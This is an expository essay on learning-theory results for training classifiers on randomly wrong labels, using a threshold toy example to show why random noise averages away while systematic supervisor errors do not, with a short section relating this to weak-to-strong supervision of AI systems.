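# Learning a True Rule from Randomly Wrong Labels: What the Method Assumes and Why Systematic Errors Defeat It

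## How wrong labels can seem to teach a correct rule

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner works out a rule from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog" or "not a dog", and the rule should also give the right label for new inputs. The labels come from a person, another model or some automatic procedure, and whatever the source, some of them are usually wrong. Yet the learner can sometimes end up more accurate than the labels it learned from, which raises the question of where the extra accuracy comes from.

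The effect appears even in a toy case. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely. The true rule, which learning theorists call the target concept, is the function from inputs to correct labels. Here it gives 0 to every number up to 50 and 1 to every number from 51 upward. The *supervisor* is whoever or whatever provides the labels. In this case it repeatedly draws a number at random and writes down a label, which is wrong with probability 20%. Each error occurs independently, so the same number can appear twice with different labels. The *student* is the learner that trains on the resulting list. It may choose any threshold t from 1 to 101, and it then answers 0 below t and 1 from t upward.

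One sensible method is to calculate each threshold's *disagreement rate*, the share of the supervisor's labels that it contradicts, and choose the threshold with the lowest rate. With few labels, the student may choose a threshold that is slightly off, but with enough labels the random flips average out and it chooses 51. It then labels all 100 numbers correctly, while the supervisor still gets a fifth of its labels wrong. The student can be more accurate than the supervisor even with the wrong threshold. A threshold of 55 mislabels only 51, 52, 53 and 54, so it is 96% accurate, and every threshold from 32 to 70 beats the supervisor's 80%.

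However many labels the student has, an unlucky run of flips can make 52 look better than 51. The usual standard for learning, called "probably approximately correct", allows for this and comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the student's rule h must, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfy $\Pr[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon$, where f is the true rule. Any two different thresholds disagree on at least one number, which is 1% of the inputs, so for any ε below 0.01 the only acceptable answer is 51. A long enough list of labels makes the chance δ of missing it as small as we like.

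### The principle that seems to fail

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a larger example in a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after making half of the answers in its training data wrong, and the network was far more accurate than the data. He concludes that this is how "smart students can be smarter than their advisor".

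However, it seems almost self-evident that a student cannot learn more about the truth from labels than the labels contain. If the list is the only evidence and a fifth of it is false, it's hard to see how the student could learn a perfectly accurate rule from it.

A loose version of the principle is simply wrong, namely that the student's accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of its labels. Accuracy belongs to labels taken one at a time, and a student with a thousand labels has more to go on than any single one of them. Nobody finds it strange that the average of a hundred readings from a shaky bathroom scale is better than one reading. (Though even this relies on an assumption. If the scale reads three kilos heavy every time, a hundred readings give a very precise wrong weight.)

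The version worth defending is about information. Whatever the student ends up knowing about the true rule came either from the labels or from something it had before it saw them. Without an assumption about how the labels relate to the truth, they don't narrow the truth down at all. For example, the correct label could be 1 on exactly the even numbers, with the supervisor making whatever errors would produce this particular list. So the student in the example must have relied on something it had before it saw the labels, and the task is to identify it.

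### What the student knew before the first label

The proposed answer is that someone told the student in advance that the true rule is a threshold and that the supervisor's mistakes scatter over the whole range without imitating some other threshold. A student who knows both things can dismiss a stray 0 at 83 with 1s on both sides, because no threshold would produce that pattern. On this account, the labels didn't have to contain the information that the 0 at 83 was a mistake, because the student could infer it from what they already knew.

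In learning theory, the *hypothesis class* is the set of rules from which the student can choose. Here it has 101 members, out of the 2^100 (roughly 10^30) possible ways to label a hundred numbers. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. It holds in the example because 51 is one of the available thresholds. It would fail if the correct label were 1 only between 40 and 60. The student could then never learn the true rule from any number of labels, even if all were correct, because the hypothesis class contains no such rule.

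In the standard theory, realizability is a promise that the target belongs to a particular class of functions, and the learner knows that class from the start. (The theory distinguishes this class from the one from which the learner picks its answer, but in the threshold example they are the same.) One reason Servedio gives for a promise of this sort is that learning needs some regularity. If a fresh fair coin toss decided every label, no learner could predict the next one. This is a modest point, but it already gives some support to the proposed answer. The theory assumes something about the target from the start, and its results describe how much a learner can do with that assumption.

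*Inductive bias* is a broader term. Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then widen. A restricted hypothesis class is one such basis, but a student can have a strong bias with no restriction at all. Suppose a student can choose any of the 2^100 rules but, among those that fit the labels about equally well, prefers the one that switches between 0 and 1 the fewest times. It can represent "1 on the even numbers", but it needs a lot of evidence to choose that rule over a threshold. The distinction matters for large neural networks, which can represent a very wide range of rules. To cover them, the proposed answer probably has to be about preferences among rules, since there is no short list of permitted rules.

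### Three supervisors with the same accuracy

The other half of the answer is how the errors are distributed, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The *noise rate*, written η, is the probability that a label is wrong. In the example η is 0.2 for every number, but a supervisor can also be wrong 20% of the time overall while making more errors on some numbers than on others.

The supervisor in the example has *random classification noise*, meaning that each label flips independently, with the same probability below one half, whatever the input. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model. A sampling process draws an input without error, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability 1 − η. It reports the correct label on heads and the reverse on tails. Angluin and Laird illustrate the model with a customs official who is learning to recognize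 smugglers from a record of past searches. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller is blamed for contraband someone else hid in their luggage. These errors occur independently, with the same probability for each traveller.

The noise rate η must be below one half because at η = 0.5 the labels carry no information about the true rule, and above 0.5 they carry information about the opposite rule. A supervisor who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the student knows to reverse every label. Angluin and Laird think the model fits cases where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them, but they don't claim that it fits everywhere.

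A *feature-dependent error* (much of the literature says "instance-dependent") is one whose probability varies with the input, so the noise rate is a function η(x). For example, a supervisor that finds numbers near the cutoff hard might mislabel those from 41 to 60 with probability 40% and all the others with probability 15%. A fifth of the inputs are in the harder range, so the overall error rate is 20%. At every number, the label this supervisor gives most often is still the correct one.

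That last property fails with a *systematic error*, which here means a feature-dependent error so frequent on some identifiable kind of input that the supervisor's usual label there is wrong. For example, a supervisor might write 0 for every number from 51 to 70 and label everything else correctly. Twenty of the hundred labels are wrong, so this supervisor is also 80% accurate, but the labels now consistently follow a different threshold, at 71.

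| Supervisor's errors | Chance of a wrong label at 55 | Chance of a wrong label at 90 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random classification noise | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Feature-dependent, but not systematic | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Systematic | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Someone who knows only that a supervisor is 80% accurate can't tell which row of the table describes that supervisor. More labels don't necessarily help. If the first and third supervisors each label the number 55 a hundred times, about 80 of the first supervisor's labels will be correct, while the third will write 0 every time.

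### Why the question arises for AI

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output, and this works less well as the output gets harder to judge. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect the problem to get worse, with future systems writing a million lines of code that no person can reliably check for safety. If a model can learn the correct rule despite its supervisor's mistakes, people could still train such systems with labels that are only partly right. Whether this works depends heavily on which mistakes people make, and there are reasons to doubt that those mistakes are random. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe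 research tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument is discussed in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, makes the stronger claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns those errors too.

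Burns and colleagues call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when a more capable student trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor, which is the hoped-for outcome. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. In the number example, if the supervisor scores 80% and the student settles on 55, the student scores 96%. If correct labels would have taken it to 100%, the PGR is 16/20, or 0.8. Computing the PGR requires some *clean labels*, meaning labels known to be correct.

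Burns and colleagues also see the danger that the student will simply learn to imitate the supervisor, mistakes included. They note that their weak supervisors, which are small language models, make instance-dependent errors that are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They are hopeful because a strong model should already have good internal representations of the task from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to draw out what it has already learned. This is the same as the proposed answer, except that earlier training replaces the person who said "the truth is a threshold".

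### Is the answer right, and is it complete?

If the answer is right, the student's success depends on what it knew in advance. The student should then lose its advantage over the supervisor if we remove either the restriction to thresholds or the assumption that the errors scatter. We can check this in the example by removing one assumption at a time.

The completeness of the proposed answer is more doubtful, because it doesn't account for repeated labels. The example has only 100 inputs, so a list of 10,000 labels contains each number about a hundred times, with fresh errors each time. A student that knew nothing about thresholds could see that around 80 of the hundred or so labels for 83 are 1s and go with the majority. Here the assumption about the noise seems to be enough, without any restriction on the hypothesis class. If so, the claim that the restriction on rules supplies all the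 missing information is too strong, at least when the supervisor labels the same input many times and errs independently each time.

Hinton's digits are a harder case for the same reason. He set the wrong labels once and kept them fixed so that the network couldn't average them out by also seeing the same image with the right label. That rules out a majority vote over repeated labels for one image. Nobody gave the network a short list of permitted rules either, so neither of the explanations that work for the numbers applies to the digits unchanged.

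## Working out when random flips average away

In the threshold example, the student chose the rule that contradicted the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that this procedure works for any finite hypothesis class, as long as the true rule is in the class and the errors are random classification noise. Their proof is short and shows where each assumption is used.

If the labels were perfect, the student could insist on a rule that matches all of them, but with noisy labels there may be no such rule. Once 83 has appeared with a 0 and later with a 1, every rule contradicts at least one of those labels.

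### What random flips do to each rule's score

Let h be any rule, and let d be its true error, the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a randomly drawn input. There are two ways for h to contradict a label. Either h is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)d, or h is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − d). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two possible answers. The disagreement rate is therefore

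$$(1-\eta)d + \eta(1-d) = \eta + (1-2\eta)d.$$

With η = 0.2, the rule 51 has d = 0 and contradicts 20% of the labels. The rule 71 is wrong on the 20 numbers from 51 to 70, so it contradicts 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32% of the labels. Noise multiplies the gap between two rules' disagreement rates by 1 − 2η, which makes the gap smaller. As long as η is below one half, this factor is positive, so a rule with a larger true error always has a higher disagreement rate.

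| Threshold | True error | Disagreement at η = 0.2 | At η = 0.45 | At η = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| 55 | 4% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 50% |
| 71 | 20% | 32% | 47% | 50% |
| 101 (always 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rules 51 and 71 give the same answer on 80 of the 100 numbers, so a flipped label on any of those counts equally for or against both. Only the labels on 51 to 70 can separate them. There, 80% of the labels are 1s, which count against 71, and 20% are 0s, which count against 51. These numbers make up a fifth of the list, so rule 51 matches more of the labels than rule 71 by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points. The student can tell which rule is better without knowing which labels are wrong, as long as the wrong ones are a minority where the two rules differ.

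Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, that this ordering holds even without realizability, when no rule available to the student is always correct. The student still finds the best of its rules, but that rule may not be good. Suppose the correct label is 1 only from 40 to 60. The best threshold is 101, which answers 0 to everything and is wrong on those 21 numbers. The student is then 79% accurate, slightly worse than its 80% accurate supervisor, even though the flips averaged away as the formula predicts.

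### How many labels are enough

The formula describes long-run rates, and a finite list gives only estimates of them. Angluin and Laird's theorem gives a sufficient length for the list:

$$m \geq \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}$$

Here m is the number of labels, N is the number of rules in the class, and ln is the natural logarithm. As before, the student's true error must stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise rate is at most η_b, a bound that the student knows in advance and that must be below one half.

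In Diochnos's version, the proof goes as follows:

1. Every rule's expected disagreement rate is η + (1 − 2η)d. This line uses *constant noise*, because the derivation put the same η in both terms. If the supervisor erred more often on the inputs where h is wrong than on the others, the two terms would need different values.
2. Some rule in the class has an expected rate of exactly η, namely the true rule. This line uses *realizability*.
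3. Call a rule bad if its true error is at least ε. By line 1, a bad rule has an expected rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η), which puts it at least ε(1 − 2η) above the true rule. If every observed rate is within half that gap of its expected value, no bad rule can win. This line needs only the earlier ones and η < 1/2.
4. For any single rule, the chance that its observed rate is off by half the gap or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, and it uses *independence*. If the supervisor simply copied out each labelled example ten times, the list would be ten times as long and no more informative.
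5. The chance that at least one of the N rules is off by that much is at most N times the figure in line 4. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound with η in it. Replacing η with the larger η_b can only lengthen the list. This line uses the finite size of the class.

For the thresholds, N = 101. With ε = δ = 0.05, the student must choose a threshold from 47 to 55, with a 5% chance of failure. At η_b = 0.2, the bound is about 18,500 labels. The rule 51 has a rate of 20% and every bad rule has a rate of at least 23%, so the student must use the list to estimate each rate to within 1.5 points. At η_b = 0.45, the gap can be as small as half a point, and the bound is about 664,000. The number of labels grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one-sixth as large requires 36 times as many. Guaranteeing exactly 51 requires ε = 0.01, which needs about 461,000 labels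 even at η_b = 0.2.

These figures are guarantees, and I would expect much shorter lists to work in practice.

In a list of 18,500 labels, the observed rate for 51 typically differs from 20% by about 0.3 percentage points, a fifth of what the proof allows. Diochnos also notes that Laird calculated a better upper bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Noise still greatly increases the number of labels needed, though. The corresponding guarantee for the thresholds takes only 153 perfect labels.

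The size of the class matters less than one might expect, because N is inside a logarithm. A class of a million rules needs about 39,000 labels where the 101 thresholds need 18,500. For infinite classes, the theory replaces ln N with a quantity based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Servedio defines as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on the whole number line have dimension 1. They can give any single point either label, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Angluin and Laird report that the classes a student can learn under random noise are exactly those with a finite dimension, which are also the ones it can learn from perfect labels. So random flips raise the number of labels the student needs without changing which classes it can learn. (Whether it needs a restricted class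 at all when there are only a hundred inputs is a separate question.)

### How random the errors have to be

The method does not require constant noise. Diochnos presents a result by Sloan in which an adversary has probability η of being allowed to change each label. The same number of labels suffices even though the adversary can then choose whether to flip the label based on everything that came before.

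If the adversary takes every chance to flip a label, the result is ordinary random noise. Restoring one flipped label to its correct value reduces the number of labels the true rule contradicts by one, and reduces the number for any other rule by at most one. The true rule's lead over a bad rule therefore never shrinks, whichever labels the adversary chooses to restore.

The adversary can do far more damage if it can choose which labels it gets a chance to flip. Diochnos constructs a case in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels gives the rule that contradicts the fewest labels a true error of at least ε. The adversary picks a region containing roughly a fraction ε of the inputs and flips a bare majority of the labels there. For ε = 0.05, that takes little more than 2.5% of the labels, whereas the student can tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%.

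### Noise at one half, and how to estimate it

At η = 0.5 every rule has a disagreement rate of 50%, so counting contradictions is useless. No other method would do better, because each label is a fair coin toss whatever the true rule is. A list produced under the threshold 51 has the same distribution as one produced under 71. Just below one half, learning is possible but takes a very large number of labels. At η_b = 0.49 the bound for the thresholds is about 16.6 million labels.

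The limit of one half applies when there are two possible labels, so it doesn't cover Hinton's experiment, which had ten digits and wrong labels on half the training examples. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each gets under 6% of the labels for a given digit, and the correct label is still by far the most common.

The theorem assumes that the student knows an upper bound on the noise rate η, but Angluin and Laird show that it can get one from the labels. The true rule is expected to disagree with the labels at a rate of η, and no rule has a lower expected rate, so the lowest observed rate of disagreement estimates η. The student doesn't know how many labels it needs for a reliable estimate until it knows how close η is to one half, so it tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time. It stops when the lowest observed rate is below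 the guess by a set margin.

In the threshold example, the first guess of 25% takes 288 labels (again with δ = 0.05) and passes only if the lowest rate is below 12.5%. The lowest rate will be near 20%, so the student almost certainly moves on. The second guess of 37.5% takes 1,241 labels and passes if the lowest rate is below 31.25%, which it should be. Finding this estimate takes few labels, but the estimate is loose. With η_b = 0.375 in the main bound, the student needs about 106,000 labels instead of 18,500.

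This method relies on realizability, meaning that the class contains the true rule. If the correct label is 1 only from 40 to 60, the best threshold contradicts about 32.6% of the labels in the long run, and the student will mistake this for the noise rate, which is actually 20%. When even the best rule in the class contradicts many labels, the supervisor may be noisy or the class may lack the true rule, and the student can't tell which from the rate alone.

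### Learning from corrected averages

Some methods that work perfectly on clean labels fail badly on noisy ones. For example, a student could set its threshold at the lowest number labelled 1, but a single stray 1 at the number 3 would wrongly lower the threshold to 3. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* attributes this kind of failure to drastic changes based on one example, and recommends relying on the statistics of large samples.

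*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this advice into a general method. In its model, the student makes *statistical queries*, such as "what share of the inputs have the label 1?", instead of seeing individual examples, and receives answers accurate to within a tolerance it chooses. Kearns proved that if a student can learn a class efficiently this way, it can also learn it efficiently from labels with random classification noise.

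The proof works by correcting the averages. For some inputs the label makes no difference to the query, so noise does no harm there. For the rest, changing the label always changes the answer from yes to no or the reverse, so the same algebra applies as for the disagreement rate:

$$\text{noisy share} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\times\text{true share}$$

The student measures the noisy share and solves for the true one. Suppose the true threshold is 71, so that 30% of the correct labels are 1s. With η = 0.2, the noisy share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%. If the student used this share uncorrected, it would choose the threshold 63. Solving for the true share gives (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 30%, so the student chooses 71.

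The correction needs a more precise value for η than a rough upper bound. Kearns has the student try many closely spaced guesses for η, run the whole learning procedure with each, and keep the rule that best agrees with the noisy labels. The correction as it stands requires a constant noise rate because it subtracts the same η everywhere.

### When the labels suffice but the search is too hard

The sample bound covers how many labels the student needs, but not how long it takes to find the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. This search is easy for thresholds, because there are only 101 rates to compare, but it can be very hard for other simple classes of rules.

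Consider rules that answer 1 exactly when every feature on some list is present (*monotone conjunctions*). With n features there are 2^n of them. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the least-contradicting one is at least as hard as the *vertex cover* problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn each point into a feature and build a list of examples:

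- For each point, there is one example that lacks only that point's feature, with the label 1. A rule contradicts one of these for every feature it requires.
- For each link, there are n + 1 copies of an example that lacks the features of the link's two ends, with the label 0. A rule contradicts all the copies unless it requires at least one of those two features.

A rule that requires all n features contradicts only n labels, so the best rule must get every link right. It must cover every link with as few features as possible, which is the vertex cover problem. That problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most computer scientists believe none exists.

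As Diochnos stresses, this makes one method of learning hard but leaves others open. Averages give an efficient alternative for conjunctions. If the true rule requires a certain feature, the correct label for every input that lacks it is 0, so 1s appear among those inputs only through flips, at the rate η. If the rule doesn't require the feature and many of the inputs that lack it should have the label 1, the share of 1s among them is clearly higher. The student can drop the features for which this share is high and keep the rest, ignoring any that are almost never absent. With 100 features, it needs statistics on each one instead of a search through 2^100 rules. The resulting rule may not be the one that contradicts the fewest labels in the list, but with enough labels its true error is very likely to be small.

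Averages don't help with one well-known class of rules, called *parity* rules. A parity rule outputs 1 when an odd number of the features in a chosen subset are present. With 100 features there are 2^100 such rules, and for ε = δ = 0.05 and η_b = 0.2 the bound is only about 162,000 labels. But if all combinations of features are equally likely, any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of the inputs. At η = 0.2 the true rule therefore contradicts 20% of the labels and every other rule contradicts 50%, including rules that differ from the true one by a single feature. The student would recognize the true rule immediately, but the error rate of a wrong rule doesn't show how close it is to the true one.

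Kearns proved that no student can learn parity rules efficiently from statistical queries, although efficient methods can learn them from perfect labels. Angluin and Laird had ended their paper by asking whether any class of rules can be learned efficiently without noise but not with a reasonable amount of it. Parity is the leading candidate. According to Diochnos, it is still a central open problem whether any efficient method can learn parity under random noise, and several cryptographic systems rely on the widespread belief that none can.

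## Removing the restriction on rules to see what it supplied

Suppose the student may now choose any of the 2^100 ways to label the numbers from 1 to 100, and the supervisor labels each number once, with random errors at η = 0.2. The student still chooses the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. Only the rule that copies all the supervisor's labels contradicts none of them, so the student repeats every mistake and is about 80% accurate, no better than its supervisor.

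A student limited to thresholds does much better with the same hundred labels. More than three-quarters of the time, the student picks a threshold from 47 to 55 and is therefore at least 96% accurate. The two students have the same evidence and method, so the difference must come from the restriction.

If the supervisor labels only 50 of the numbers, the unrestricted student also has to label the other 50. Suppose 83 is one of them. For every rule that matches the supervisor's labels and gives 83 a 1, there is another that matches them and gives it a 0. The supervisor's labels provide no reason to prefer either rule, so the student can only guess. If half of its guesses are right, it is 65% accurate overall, which is worse than the supervisor.

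### The no-free-lunch theorem

The trouble with the unlabelled numbers has nothing to do with noise. It would be the same if all 50 labels were correct, and the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, state it for any learning method A that chooses between two labels on a set of inputs X, and for any number of examples m smaller than |X|/2. For each such A and m there is a distribution D of labelled examples with two properties:

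1. Some rule f makes no errors at all on D.
2. With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of m independent examples from D, the rule that A produces has an error of at least 1/8.

For the hundred numbers, the theorem covers any list of up to 49 labels, all of them correct.

The proof uses the same pairing as the guess about 83. Take 2m inputs, all equally likely, and consider every possible way to label them. The student sees at most m of the inputs. For any input it hasn't seen, sort the possible true rules into pairs that differ only on that input. Both rules in a pair produce the same training list, so the student gives the same answer under both and is wrong under exactly one. Its error on unseen inputs therefore averages one half over all the rules. At least half of the inputs are unseen, which puts its overall error at one quarter or more on average. Some particular rule must then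 give it an expected error of at least one quarter. If the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is exactly one quarter, so the probability must be at least 1/7. (Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has formalized this version of the theorem in a machine-checked proof.)

The figures get worse when the list covers a smaller share of the inputs. An exercise in the same textbook shows that if there are at least k times as many inputs as labels, some rule gives the student an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With ten correct labels for the hundred numbers, that is 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

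Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that the bad distribution depends on both the method and the number of examples, so the theorem doesn't imply that there is one task on which a given method fails however many examples it gets. A related result by Wolpert is that all methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible world. Sutherland replies that we don't live in a world drawn uniformly at random, and experience shows that some classes of rules work better than others.

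Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) ask how there can be a theory of learning if no learning method has a formal justification. The threshold student's guarantee, at least, does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. The guarantee covers only cases where the true rule is a threshold, while the theorem's proof depends on allowing any rule to be the true one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the proof still works for a restricted class if there are 2m inputs that the class can label in every possible way, where m is the number of training examples. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so they cannot label even two inputs in every possible way, and the condition fails at m = 1.

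A small class isn't enough, though. Sutherland notes that the standard measures of a class's size don't change if we reverse the answers of all its rules on some fixed set of inputs. If we reverse the answers of all 101 thresholds on the even numbers, the new class is the same size as the original and needs the same number of labels under Angluin and Laird's bound. But if the true rule is the threshold 51, the best rule in the reversed class is only 51% accurate. The restriction helps the first student because the class it leaves is small and also happens to contain the true rule.

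### Measuring how well a class can fit coin tosses

An informal explanation of the threshold student's success is that "the noise is not in the class", meaning that no threshold can reproduce a scatter of random flips. We can put a number on this. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, take m inputs, and toss a fair coin for each one to get a random sign σ. Then find the rule whose answers best match these meaningless signs, and average the result over many rounds of tossing:

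$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

This is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class on those inputs. It is 0 for a class with only one rule, which matches half the signs on average, and 1 for a class that can always match all of them.

By Massart's lemma, the best-matching of N rules has an average correlation of at most √(2 ln N / m) with m random signs. Any single rule's correlation with the signs averages zero and is typically about 1/√m in size, and choosing the best of N rules raises this only by a factor of about √(2 ln N). For 101 thresholds and 10,000 labels, the limit is about 0.03, so even the best threshold matches at most about 51.5% of the signs on average. If every labelling is allowed and the 10,000 inputs are all different, the correlation is 1, because some rule matches every sign.

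This number also limits how far random flips can mislead the student. A general result in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David implies that, for labels written as ±1, the chosen rule's long-run disagreement rate exceeds the best available rate by at most this number on average. For the thresholds, that average excess is at most 3 percentage points. At η = 0.2, the difference between two rules' disagreement rates is 0.6 times the difference between their true errors, so the student's expected true error is at most 0.03/0.6, or about 5%. For the unrestricted class, the same calculation allows any error from 0 to 100%.

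However, the correlation is 1 only when the inputs are all different. If 10,000 labels cover only a hundred numbers, each number has about a hundred labels, and a rule must give the same answer every time a number appears. The random signs for one number will rarely all agree. With exactly a hundred labels for each number, the unrestricted class achieves a correlation of only about 0.08, even though it contains all 2^100 rules.

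### Eleven labels for every number

That figure of 0.08 is evidence against the claim that the restricted class alone makes the noise hard to fit. Repeating the labels also made it hard to fit, without ruling out any labelling.

Suppose the supervisor labels every number eleven times, with an independent 20% chance of error each time, and the student takes the majority label for each number. The student gets a number wrong only if at least six of the eleven labels are wrong, which has a 1.17% chance of happening. With 1,100 labels in total, the student is then almost 99% accurate on average, without assuming anything about which rules are possible.

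| Labels for each number | Majority wrong at η = 0.2 | Majority wrong at η = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 39.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 36.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 30.6% |

Majority voting is the same method as the earlier one, because among all 2^100 rules, the rule that follows the majority on each number contradicts the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird's bound also applies to this class, because the class is finite, though the table suggests that far fewer labels than the bound requires are enough in practice.

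Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David analyse the case of a single input with many noisy labels, and their lower bound applies to every method of combining those labels. At η = 0.2, no method can guarantee a chance of error as low as 1.2% with fewer than five labels. As η approaches one half, the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², just as it did for the thresholds. To reach a 1.2% chance of error, majority voting needs eleven labels per number at η = 0.2 and roughly 500 at η = 0.45.

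The majority-vote student can beat its supervisor because the supervisor's errors are independent each time it labels the same number, and because it mislabels each number with probability below one half. That probability can vary from number to number. For the supervisor who mislabels the numbers from 41 to 60 with probability 40%, eleven votes reduce the error there to about 25%, and more votes would reduce it further.

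Both properties can fail. Someone who believes "seperate" is the correct spelling will give the same wrong answer all eleven times. The errors are perfectly dependent, so the eleven labels contain no more information than one. Systematic errors, such as always labeling the numbers from 51 to 70 as 0, violate the other property, and the unrestricted student learns these errors perfectly.

### What each assumption contributes

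The majority-vote student still has to guess the label of any number the supervisor hasn't labelled, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. If the supervisor labels 50 of the numbers a million times each, the student will know the correct labels for those 50 almost for certain but will learn nothing about the rest. We can avoid this in the toy example by labelling every number, but we can't do the same in most real problems. A system that recognizes dogs, for example, has to classify photographs that nobody has labelled.

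Restricting the rules to thresholds makes a label on one number evidence about other numbers too. A label of 1 on 60 counts against every threshold above 60, including every threshold that would label 83 as 0. The threshold student therefore needs few labels. With one label per number, it is usually at least 96% accurate, while the majority-vote student needs about seven per number to reach the same accuracy.

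The condition on the noise has a different job. When labels conflict, something has to determine which of them to believe, and the assumption that errors are rarer than one half tells the student to believe the more common one. The restriction on rules doesn't usually settle this. If the class contains both a rule and its exact opposite, a list that one of them produces with 20% noise is indistinguishable from a list that the other produces with 80% noise. (The thresholds are a partial exception. They all run from 0 to 1, so if most of the low numbers had 1s and most of the high numbers had 0s, the student could work out that the supervisor was usually wrong.)

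The class restriction therefore does not supply all the missing information. Repeated independent labels can make it unnecessary on the inputs they cover, and where it is necessary, it must be combined with an assumption about the errors. But to be accurate on inputs that have no labels, the student does seem to need something that connects them to the labelled ones. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, yet Hinton's digit network recognized new images, so it must have had some such connection.

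### Swapping the truth and the errors

There is a simple reason why no student can do without assumptions altogether. Write 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so that every label is the sum of the true answer and the error, with 1 + 1 counting as 0:

$$y_i = f(x_i) \oplus e_i$$

If we reverse the true rule on any set of inputs and also reverse which labels there are errors, the two changes cancel and every label stays the same. For instance, a list with 0s up to 70 and 1s from 71 could come from a true rule that switches from 0 to 1 at 51 and a supervisor who always gets 51 to 70 wrong. It could equally come from a true rule that switches at 71 and a supervisor who makes no errors.

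With one label for each of the hundred numbers, each of the 2^100 possible rules has exactly one pattern of errors that turns it into the observed list. The student can't choose between these explanations without assuming that some are more likely than others.

Random classification noise is such an assumption, but on its own it favors explanations with fewer errors. At η = 0.2, each error removed from an explanation makes the observed list four times as likely. If all rules are equally plausible beforehand, the best single explanation is that the supervisor made no errors, even though the student expects about twenty. A restriction to thresholds normally excludes that explanation. Labeling the same number many times is another way to solve the problem. If 83 is labeled 1 eighty times and 0 twenty times, a true label of 0 would mean that the supervisor was wrong eighty times out of a hundred,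 which is extremely unlikely under the noise condition.

Researchers use the same idea to prove that some kinds of noise are impossible to overcome. Diochnos describes it as the *method of induced distributions*: if two rules, each with its own pattern of corruption, produce identical data, no number of examples is enough to tell them apart. The classic use involves an adversary who has a probability η of being able to tamper with each example, and who can replace the input as well as the label. Suppose two rules disagree on a share ε of the inputs. Untampered examples from that region appear at a rate of (1 − η)ε. If the adversary inserts examples from the same region with the opposite label at the same rate, the data can't be used to choose between the rules. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). A student that must keep its error below 5% therefore can't tolerate 4.8% of this noise.

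Similar limits hold when only the labels are wrong but the noise rate can vary with the input. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove that no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate, unless the student has clean samples or makes strong assumptions. *Label Noise* (2024) attributes the unavoidable error to inputs whose noisy labels carry too little signal about the correct ones. If these inputs make up a share ε of the total and there are K possible labels, the unavoidable error is (1 − 1/K)ε. For two labels this is ε/2, the same error as guessing at random on all of those inputs.

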